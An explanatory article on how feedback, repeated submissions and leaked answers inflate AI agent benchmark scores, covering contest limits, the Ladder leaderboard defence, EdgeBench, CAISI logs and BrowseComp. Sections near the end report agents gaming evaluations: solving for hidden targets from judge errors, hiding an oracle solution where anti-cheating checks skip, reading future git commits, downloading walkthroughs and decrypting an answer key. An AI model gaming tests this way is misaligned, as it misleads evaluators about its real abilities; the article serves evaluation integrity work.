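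To see whether a tuned harness helps on other tasks, the researchers split the 89 tasks into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for a final test. The average score on the 34 held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not help either, as its score went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

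The numbers don't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that this is a sign of severe overfitting. Harness evolution had added only 2.1 points to pass@1 on the tasks it was tuned on, and one task out of 34 accounts for 2.9 points. The held-out test gives no evidence of a general improvement, but it could easily have missed a small one. The larger gain from harness evolution, from 67.6% to 79.0%, appears only when the tests are used to pick the best of five attempts, and five plain attempts with the original harness did better.

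Tuning was more useful in games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the player must discover, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Any player can see their progress in these games, so the agent was using ordinary feedback. On a second set of games, which includes NetHack, the reported figure is the highest score in a twelve-hour run, so it also reflects selection of the best result.

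### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

Without the hidden tests, an agent can still use a weaker check, such as a project's existing tests or another model's opinion. Suppose the agent makes independent attempts until one passes the check. Each attempt is correct with probability p. A correct attempt passes with probability t, and an incorrect one passes with probability f.

On any draw, the chance of a right answer that the checker accepts is p·t, and the chance of a wrong answer that it accepts is (1 − p)·f. A rejection changes nothing, because the next draw has the same chances. The answer that finally gets through is therefore right with probability

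p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the result is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. More draws make the checker more likely to accept something, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

| Maximum draws | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | pass@k with a perfect checker |
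|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 23.5% | 20.7% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At 50 draws, pass@k is practically 100%, while a user relying on the imperfect checker gets a wrong answer three times in ten.

Wrong acceptances lower the ceiling more than wrong rejections do in this example. If the checker accepted every right answer (t = 1), the ceiling would rise only to 71.4%. Halving f to 0.05 instead would raise it to 82.6%. A proof checker such as Lean has f = 0 for a correctly stated theorem, so the ceiling is 100% and approaching it only takes more draws.

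Aider's experiment gives a rough real value, since 29% of the first attempts that its existing tests accepted were correct. If every later attempt had been as good as the first and all tasks had been equally hard, the success rate with endless retries would have levelled off at 29%, slightly above the 26.3% reached with six attempts.

Tasks are rarely equally hard, and this lowers the ceiling further. With the same checker and the same average p of 0.2, an agent might succeed 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The ceiling is then 86% on the first half and zero on the second, where the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer. The average ceiling is 43% instead of 70%.

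### What wrong acceptances cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They used HumanEval's original, fairly thin tests as the checker, then used the much larger set in HumanEval+ to determine whether the accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per problem from each model and repeated the experiment on a second benchmark, MBPP+.

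Among programs that passed the thin tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several weaker models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile code. But part of the pattern follows from the formula alone, because a lower p gives a lower ceiling even if every model's wrong answers pass the checker equally often. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

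They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that the checker accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when they ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

The formula helps explain why a limit exists. Another draw is worthwhile only if p·t exceeds the penalty times (1 − p)·f, which in the example above means a penalty below about 2.4. On a single task this condition never changes, however many draws have failed. But an agent facing a mixture of tasks doesn't know whether it has an easy or a hard one. Easy tasks usually pass within a few draws, so after several rejections the task is probably hard, and the next acceptance is more likely to be a mistake.

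It is uncertain how far these numbers carry over. The models date from 2024 and the problems are short. When the penalty was small, the best number of attempts was much higher for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their checker used human-written tests and never rejected a correct program, but model-written tests may.

Their method also exposes a weakness in benchmarks that use the same tests to choose an answer and to score it. Every accepted answer then counts as right, so f disappears from the results and the score can rise towards 100%. Brown and colleagues found a related problem on SWE-bench Lite, where the tests for 11.3% of tasks gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same patch. An agent with 250 attempts has many chances to pass such a test by luck, although excluding those tasks did not change their results much.

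### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, shows how much a limit on scored submissions matters. The 2024 contest had six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the o1-based system that OpenAI entered. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem. It wrote its own random test inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and results on the public and self-written tests. It submitted up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtask and moving on from any subtask it had solved.

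With its selection procedure, the system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14 without a selection procedure, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could already write the better programs, and the extra 149 points came from using the official scoring to find them instead of the system's own checks.

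Later models no longer needed the relaxed limit. OpenAI's o3 model scored 395.64 on the same 2024 problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that an OpenAI system placed sixth against 330 human participants at the 2025 contest, under the 50-submission limit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, reached gold level on the 2025 problems when candidates were grouped and ranked before submission.

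*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 in a 2026 coding contest, where the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The team ran the system unofficially during the contest, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the human contestants.

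These systems still used the official scoring. The general version of NVIDIA's method submits programs in rounds of ten and uses the subtask scores from each round to guide the next. On the 2025 problems, its larger model scored 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth, passing the gold threshold of 438.3 only in the third. Ficek and colleagues did not report a run of fifty submissions without feedback, so the effect of the guidance can't be separated from the effect of the extra submissions. Taking the best subtask results from 200 unguided samples gave 505 points, so the guided method scored almost as much with a quarter as many scored programs.

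Feedback on fifty submissions is fair in the contest because human contestants get it too. A programmer who asks the same model for an algorithm at work has no official judge, so they can't judge from a contest score how good the one program they receive will be.

Limits on attempts can also be hard to identify in ordinary benchmark reports. For SWE-bench Verified, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives every model "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" and counts a failure after five as an incorrect attempt. The retries could be for attempts that produce no usable patch, which would give the model no oracle information, or for patches that the hidden tests reject, which would make the score closer to pass@5.

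### Research agents that must pick one result

Selection matters even when an agent has a reasonable check of its own. In MLE-bench, agents compete in past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. An agent may build many models over a day but submits only one, and it earns a medal if that model would have placed high enough among the human entrants. It normally chooses the model by comparing scores on validation data, labelled examples it has set aside from training.

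In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) improved how the agent searches for solutions, which raised its medal rate on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. They also tested letting the agent choose its final model by the hidden test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that this raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. That is more than the 8 points gained from the better search.

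The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Toledo and colleagues had attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning that the agent fit its models too closely to the validation data, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced most of the problem to how agents measured their own results. Agents scored different candidates on different splits of the data, and bugs in their scoring code sometimes gave a useless model a perfect score.

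In the follow-up system, the agent no longer measures its own performance. The system splits the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice, and hides the labels in the last two parts from the agent. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, it reached an average percentile rank among human entrants of 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Without the fixed split, it reached 56.8% and then stalled at 56.3%.

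Choosing by the hidden test score would have added only about 4 more percentile points. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 9 to 13, which was based on medals. But the remaining gap is small, and the system narrowed it without using the test labels. A company with its own labelled data could do the same, though it would have to train on a fifth less of that data.

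## Learning the hidden answers from repeated scores

The scorer computes every score from the hidden answers, so each score carries some information about them. An agent that is allowed enough submissions can learn enough about the answers to score well without being able to do the task.

### What one score gives away

Suppose an agent has to predict a hidden number, and the scorer returns the absolute error, the distance between the guess and the number. The agent guesses 0 and gets an error of 7, so the number is 7 or −7. It then guesses 1. An error of 6 means the number is 7, and an error of 8 means it is −7. Any two different guesses are enough to identify the number. If the scorer lists a separate error for each of 500 cases, the agent can guess 0 for every case, then 1 for every case, and work out all 500 numbers from those two submissions.

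An agent learns the labels more slowly when the scorer returns only the overall share of correct answers. On a test with 1,000 yes/no labels, it can submit any list of answers, then change one and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right; otherwise, the old one was. Each resubmission reveals one label, so learning them all this way takes about 1,000 submissions.

Cleverer strategies exist, but the information in each score limits them. A score on 1,000 labels has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10, bits of information. If the labels are as unpredictable as coin tosses, they contain 1,000 bits, and no strategy can be sure of finding them all with fewer than 101 scores. A right-or-wrong verdict on the whole list carries at most one bit, and usually far less, because an agent that guesses blindly learns almost nothing from being told that its 1,000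 answers are not all correct.

### Adding up random guesses

An agent can raise its score long before it is certain of any label. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where participants submit lists of predictions and see how they score. Without looking at the data, the attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that get at least half the labels right. It then predicts each label by majority vote among the lists it kept.

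A slightly stronger version also uses the lists that score below half. If a list is right on 48% of the labels, flipping every answer makes it right on 52%.

With 1,000 labels, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Flipping every list that scores below 50% raises the average score to 51.3%. With 100 lists, each label then gets an average of 51.3 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. Discarding the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them leaves only about 50, and the vote reaches 57%. Both methods beat resubmitting the best of the 100 random lists, which would score only about 54%.

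For k submissions and n labels, the vote's expected accuracy is roughly

1/2 + √(k/n)/π

as long as k is much smaller than n. The table compares it with the method of testing one label at a time and guessing the rest.

| Submissions | Majority vote on 1,000 labels | One label at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 360 | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 100% |

The attack improves accuracy only on the labels used to compute the score. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The attack's leaderboard score rose while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about half. Rounding the published scores doesn't help unless it is very coarse. The attack still works when each score is off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels used to compute it. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle was rounding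 to five decimal places, which changes a score by far less.

A developer who tries many small changes, keeps those that score a little better and combines them is running a mild version of the same attack, even without intending to.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the best score so far is 60%. A submission that gets 62% of the labels right receives the reply "60%", and so does one that gets 41% right. A submission at 64% receives a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of 3, so the participant sees 63%.

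The attacker can no longer sort random lists into slightly good and slightly bad ones, because nearly all of them get the same reply. Each success also raises the score that the next one must beat. With a 3-point margin, the displayed score can change only about 33 times, however many submissions the participant makes.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can raise the error in the displayed best score in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. With a well-chosen margin, the Ladder keeps the error to the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), even against a participant who uses every earlier reply. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 labels the Ladder's expression rises from 0.17 at 100 submissions to 0.21 at 10,000. The ordinary leaderboard's rises from 0.32 to above 1, at which point the score may be meaningless. The Ladder's guarantee is still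 loose for small test sets, and many agent tasks have far fewer than 1,000 hidden cases.

The margin also hides real improvements that are smaller than the margin. Blum and Hardt therefore give a version of the Ladder that sets the margin from the data, so that a submission must beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because that contest had little overfitting.

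A participant with several accounts can get around part of the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden labels needed to keep the Ladder's error within a given bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agent copies that share notes would have the same effect, unless the harness counted their submissions together.

### Four hundred submissions to a hidden judge

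An agent can submit hundreds of times overnight, while a person entering a contest might submit a few times a day. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours and can repeatedly submit their work to a hidden judge. While building and stress-testing the tasks, the researchers searched the transcripts for runs that raised the score without using the intended skill.

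One task asked for a program that simulates how a fluid flows behind a cylinder. The judge returned the absolute error for each hidden case. An agent treated these errors as equations, solved them for the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions, and submitted a lookup table. The table scored 1.000, the maximum, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. Two submissions are enough to work out a single number from its absolute error. The agent needed far more, perhaps because each error summarised many points in the flow, or because it did not find the method at once.

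In another task, an agent had to write a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which every run is different. The program initially used a fixed random seed, a number that makes its random choices the same in every run. The agent removed the seed after recognising that more varied results would improve its chance of getting one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. The agent benefited from selection, because the best of its many scores counted, and not from learning hidden answers.

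In a task about teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the judge tested every submission on a single episode with the same seed, so agents could fit their controllers to that one course. One controller scored 301.5 on the judge's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes that the agent ran locally. In another run, the agent searched for a small hand-written controller by testing candidates directly against the judge's formula.

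In two other cases, the answers were within the agent's reach. In a program-writing task, an agent noticed that the anti-cheating checks skipped one directory and put an oracle-based solution there. That solution scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended route scored 0.121. In a finance task, an agent tried to find the target data on the web, but the harness had blocked its network access.

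Zhu and colleagues revised or excluded the affected tasks, and the benchmark's results don't include these runs. The researchers were looking for failures, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often agents do this. But the cases show that agents can carry out such attacks in practice, and that the attacks can have a very large effect on a score.

### Separating the agent from the judge

EdgeBench's harness runs each task in two isolated containers, each with its own files. The work container holds the task materials and any local tests the agent is allowed to use. When the agent submits, a server copies its work into a fresh judge container. The judge container runs the hidden tests, returns the feedback the task permits, and is then destroyed. The agent therefore can't read or alter the hidden tests.

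Isolation does not remove the information in the feedback itself. The cylinder agent could have rebuilt the targets without seeing any forbidden file. To address this, Zhu and colleagues removed or combined feedback that could reveal hidden targets, limited the number of submissions, and imposed waiting times between them. For tasks with random outcomes, the judge now uses several hidden seeds.

These measures differ in strength. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the cooldown was 120 seconds, which allows up to 360 submissions in 12 hours. With that many submissions, random voting could reach 68% accuracy on 1,000 yes/no labels. Allowing a quarter as many would about halve the attack's gain, because the gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Coarser feedback is the stronger measure where the judge would otherwise return exact errors, since two exact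 errors can be enough to determine a hidden number.

Scoring on several seeds makes a lucky score less likely and prevents the agent from fitting its controller to a single course. If the judge kept the same seeds for a whole run, an agent could still fit its controller to that set, though it would need more submissions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls will not stop every attack of this kind.

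### Learning the task or learning the judge

EdgeBench gives agents this feedback on purpose. Zhu and colleagues argue that experts work in two loops. In a fast local loop, they run tests, look at errors and revise. In a slower outer loop, they use feedback from reviewers, clients or deployment to correct faults that their own tests missed. Zhu and colleagues argue that a benchmark without such feedback cannot measure learning and leaves the agent guessing what the evaluation rewards.

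This is a reasonable description of expert work, and for some of the tasks it settles the question. The benchmark includes 13 theorem-proving tasks, where a user could run the same proof checker. In a circuit-layout task, the agent tries to minimise wire length, which any user can measure. The argument is weaker for scientific predictions with hidden targets. An engineer who could compute the exact error of every prediction would already have the measurements and not need the predictions.

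The amount of feedback also matters. In a task based on the first detection of gravitational waves, the agent had to recreate the published analysis from the raw detector data. The judge scored the waveforms and spectrograms from the Hanford and Livingston detectors and the inferred motion of the two black holes. An agent using GPT-5.5 submitted 224 times in 12 hours, getting far more reviews than a scientist would get on a paper in that time. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of the submissions improved it by at least 0.1 points.

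Some of what this agent learned was useful. The component scores showed that its estimate of the black holes' motion was weak, and better calibration of the source model raised that score from 64 to 89. Later, it concentrated on the Hanford waveform and raised that score from 47 to 95 by shifting the signal in time and fitting the remaining error. The Livingston waveform finished at only 57.1, and both spectrograms scored below 45. A better general method should have helped both detectors, so the gap between them suggests that the agent fitted part of its answer to the judge's target. Running its finished program on a different gravitational-wave event would help test this.

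The judge that gives the agent feedback also produces its score, so the two explanations are hard to separate. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* announcement (2026) describes the benchmark's curves as measuring how well an agent improves from feedback, rather than how well it solves a task in one attempt. But these curves would not show a fall in the score after the judge stopped giving feedback. They also plot the best score so far, which can never go down, so an agent that made no progress but had noisy scores would still produce a rising curve, as the NetHack agent's best and mean scores illustrate.

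Zhu and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the improvement. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. Repeated sampling therefore can't account for the whole rise, and the 6.9-point difference is good evidence that accumulated experience helps.

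However, that experience includes everything the judge returned. An agent in a continuous run keeps what it has learned about the task and the hidden targets, while a restarted agent loses both. The same doubt applies to the claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, which is based on how much their scores rise in two hours on 18 tasks. Newer models may be learning the tasks faster, getting better at using the judge, or both.

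The harness already has most of what an evaluator needs to separate them. It scores a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. An evaluator could run the same tasks with the judge's replies switched off and compare the snapshot scores with those from the original runs. They could also reserve some hidden cases for the final score and exclude them from the feedback, as Kaggle does when it computes final rankings from labels that never affected the public leaderboard.

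### Developers who tune on the scored tasks

Developers can pass information from the scores to an agent before the run begins. They try a prompt, check the benchmark score, change the prompt and repeat, much like the second agent that rewrote harnesses for Terminal-Bench. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt are equally good, and an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks with any of them. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 59%. A developer who reports only that score overstates the agent's expected performance by about 9 points.

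This problem appeared in language model research before agents were common. Few-shot learning means doing a task after seeing only a handful of examples, and early results with large models seemed impressive. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. Their paper tests what happens without those extra examples.

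In one experiment, researchers asked nine models to complete factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 possible prompts for each. To choose a prompt using only five examples, the researchers held out each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four with each prompt. They also tried choosing prompts by how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, and only slightly more accurate than a prompt picked at random.

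Some of those 5 to 7 points may be luck, since the best prompt was chosen for having the highest accuracy on held-out examples. The earlier results would have benefited from the same kind of luck, so this doesn't make them more credible.

Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, on eight language tasks. It averaged 77.2% with the best settings, but 73.0% when they chose the settings by cross-validation on the 32 training examples. The lower score is below the 76.8% and 74.1% listed for two older methods. ADAPET's apparent improvement over those methods had depended on validation examples that someone with only 32 examples would not have.

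They recommended that researchers count every example used to make any decision about a method, list all the prompts they considered, and report how many times they ran the final test, ideally once. The same advice applies to agent benchmarks, where scores from repeated runs can influence a developer's choice of tools, memory and instructions as well as the prompt.

### A playbook written with and without the answers

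An agent can also improve by keeping notes from one task to the next. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called ACE that keeps such notes in a "playbook" of short entries. After each task, ACE calls a language model once to examine what went right and wrong, and again to turn the lessons into new entries. The system had access to the correct answer when drawing lessons in some experiments but not in others.

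The experiments covered two ways of building the playbook. In the offline version, the system learns from a separate set of training tasks before it takes the test. In the online version, it learns during the test, updating the playbook after it answers each question. Seeing the correct answer to question 7 therefore comes too late to affect the score on that question, but it can help the agent answer question 8.

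The tests were AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps, and two financial tasks. In FiNER, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. All results below use DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Test | No playbook | Playbook without correct answers | Playbook with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
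| Finance average, offline | 69.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Finance average, online | 69.1% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| FiNER only, online | 70.7% | 67.3% | 76.7% |

On AppWorld, the correct answers account for only 2.2 of the 17 points gained. The agent runs code there and can see whether it worked, so it has useful feedback even without the answers. On FiNER, a model that picks the wrong one of 139 labels gets no error message. Without the correct answers, its playbook filled up with lessons that made it perform worse than it did with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method depends on reliable feedback.

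Correct answers did not help in every test. In the online test on Formula, the system scored 76.5% with them and 78.5% without, a difference small enough to be noise.

The offline answers came from training tasks, so they gave the agent no direct information about the test. Any company with correctly labelled reports could build a playbook the same way. The online answers came from the scored questions themselves, so the 76.7% on FiNER is realistic only for a user who corrects every label before the next question arrives. A firm whose accountants review only an occasional sample should expect a score closer to 67.3%, and might get better results with the playbook switched off.

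## Answers left within the agent's reach

An agent can get oracle information without the scorer if it can find the answer itself. Many benchmarks allow this because their tasks come from past events. A solved bug makes a convenient task because it comes with a working fix and tests, but the fix is already public. The corrected username pattern is in every later release of Django and in the project's public history. The SWE-bench dataset, which anyone can download, lists the fix beside the bug report. Competitors often publish walkthroughs of puzzles from past hacking competitions, and old exam questions appear with their answers on revision sites and forums.

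### What CAISI found in its own logs

In late 2025, CAISI searched agent transcripts that it had collected for other purposes. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case.

| Unintended solutions found | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks): flag or walkthrough online | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks): newer code online | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

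In one of GPT-5's cases on Cybench, a set of past competition puzzles, the model downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the characters that begin a flag, and submitted the match. CAISI found no such cases among six other models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 fetched newer versions of the library it was supposed to fix, either from GitHub or by installing the latest release and reading its source. In one transcript, it wrote that it would download the developers' change for "a lesson".

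CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages each task depends on, but the same connection gave them access to the rest of the web. Closing the network would not have stopped every leak, because CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string in a task configuration file they could read.

The two SWE-bench cases could have raised o3's score by at most 0.4 points. A single Cybench task is worth 2.5 points, so a few successful searches affect that score more. But CAISI ran the Cybench tasks a different number of times for each model, so its counts can't be used to calculate a rate or a corrected score. The search tool may also have missed cases.

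### Fixes in the repository's history

Software projects usually record their changes with a program called Git, which stores each change as a "commit". Resetting a project's files to just before a fix leaves the later commits in the agent's copy. An agent that lists the whole history, not only the commits leading up to the current files, can find and read the fix.

Users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching the history in this way in 2025, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The maintainers had already tried to hide later commits, but their code missed some, so they released new task containers with those commits removed. After a quick search, they believed the leak had affected only a small fraction of runs.

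CAISI's logs fit that belief. Opus 4 looked at later commits in some runs, but CAISI found no run in which it saw the official fix for its task. In one run, it searched the commit history for a number connected with the tests for its bug and found a later commit that changed related tests. Such a commit helps less than the fix would, but it can still show an agent what the hidden tests check.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, lists SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench as other benchmarks with the same fault. Poolside also found a smaller leak in SWE-bench Multilingual, whose makers had removed each project's other branches but left tags, which are labels attached to particular commits. Any tag that points to a later commit can lead an agent to the fix.

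Evaluators have closed the route in different ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a harness that deletes all history after the original bug report, installs the needed packages in advance and gives the agent no network access. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, replaces the entire history with a single commit and restores the history only for scoring. Cursor's method is simpler and leaves no forgotten tags, but Epoch's is closer to real work because a developer can read old commits to learn why someone wrote a line the way they did.

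Cursor's harness also lets agents install packages from an approved list of registries and blocks all other traffic. Cursor calls this a best-effort control, but o3's behaviour in CAISI's logs suggests that an agent could get around it by installing the repaired version of the library under test from a registry that serves the newest release of every package. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to block that package or offer only releases older than the bug report.

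After these repairs, OpenAI still stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, because some tests were faulty and models had been trained on solutions, not because of the history leak. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced it. Deleting the later commits would not have prevented this.

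OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), found widespread faults in that benchmark too. SWE-bench's website still hosts a leaderboard for Verified. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no such leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes checks for leaks.

### What the 15% figure covers

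Agents that search the web can find a benchmark's questions and answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested this at the data company Scale AI with three Perplexity search agents. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, along with the factual quiz SimpleQA and the science test GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

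That happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4% of GPQA questions. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face were behind an access gate, but other users had re-uploaded them without one. Some had also removed the "canary string", a marker that lets developers recognise a benchmark and keep it out of training data.

Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy by about 15% on the contaminated questions. NIST repeats the figure as if it applied to the models' overall performance, which would be a far larger effect. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity agent, had 84 contaminated questions on HLE. If the 15% means percentage points, the agent lost about 13 correct answers, or 0.5 points on the full exam. Han and colleagues also describe the overall drops as modest.

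The 0.5 points cover only Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues identified leaks by looking for the benchmark's name in page addresses. They could not count answers on blogs, in papers or under another name. When they restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA. Newer pages had therefore helped, though some may have contained useful information rather than answers.

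The risk also depends on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Medical questions with the answers attached

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks beyond a single site. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web over many steps and combines what it finds into an answer, on questions from six medical benchmarks. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results that link to benchmark material, opened pages that contain the wording or source of the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

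Tongyi found the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical entrance exams. It found answers to about 8% of the questions in the medical part of MMLU and 3% or less in each of the other four benchmarks. A different agent might find far more. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, whereas Tongyi found answers to under 3% of the questions in that benchmark.

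When the agent found a leaked answer, it usually got the question right. It scored 97.5% on MedMCQA questions where it found the answer but no separate leak of the question's context. Wang and colleagues put accuracy after such leaks at over 95% however difficult the test, but in their own results the agent got only 72.7% of 22 such questions right on MedXpertQA. It therefore sometimes saw the answer and still chose another.

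Their headline estimate, that leaks can inflate a score by up to 4%, is less well supported. It matches a comparison on 149 HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions with no leak. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points. The rest of the 4-point gap could come from weaker leaks or from differences between the questions.

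The same comparison gives the opposite result on MedMCQA, where the agent did better on questions without leaks (90.2%) than overall (87.3%). Leaked answers can't explain a lower score, so the two groups of questions must have differed in other ways, perhaps because the agent searched longer on hard questions. Blocking a source and rerunning the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

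### BrowseComp and its answer key

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions with hard-to-find answers. Because these benchmarks measure web search, evaluators can't switch off the web. Their usual defence is to block sites that carry the benchmark and then review the transcripts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that in March 2026 an improved detection system flagged additional "unintended solutions" that the company's review had missed in runs it had already scored. Some answers had leaked onto web pages. In other cases, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key.

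Anthropic counted both kinds together in its corrections. It also rechecked the scores of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the multi-agent setup, one agent divides the work among several others.

| Model and setup | Newly flagged | Correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Rerun, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
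| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Rerun, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and reran the flagged questions. Opus 4.6 still answered eight of its eleven correctly, so it could often solve these questions without the shortcut. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered its score to about 85.9% and removed credit for those eight. The single-agent scores may be slightly too low for this reason.

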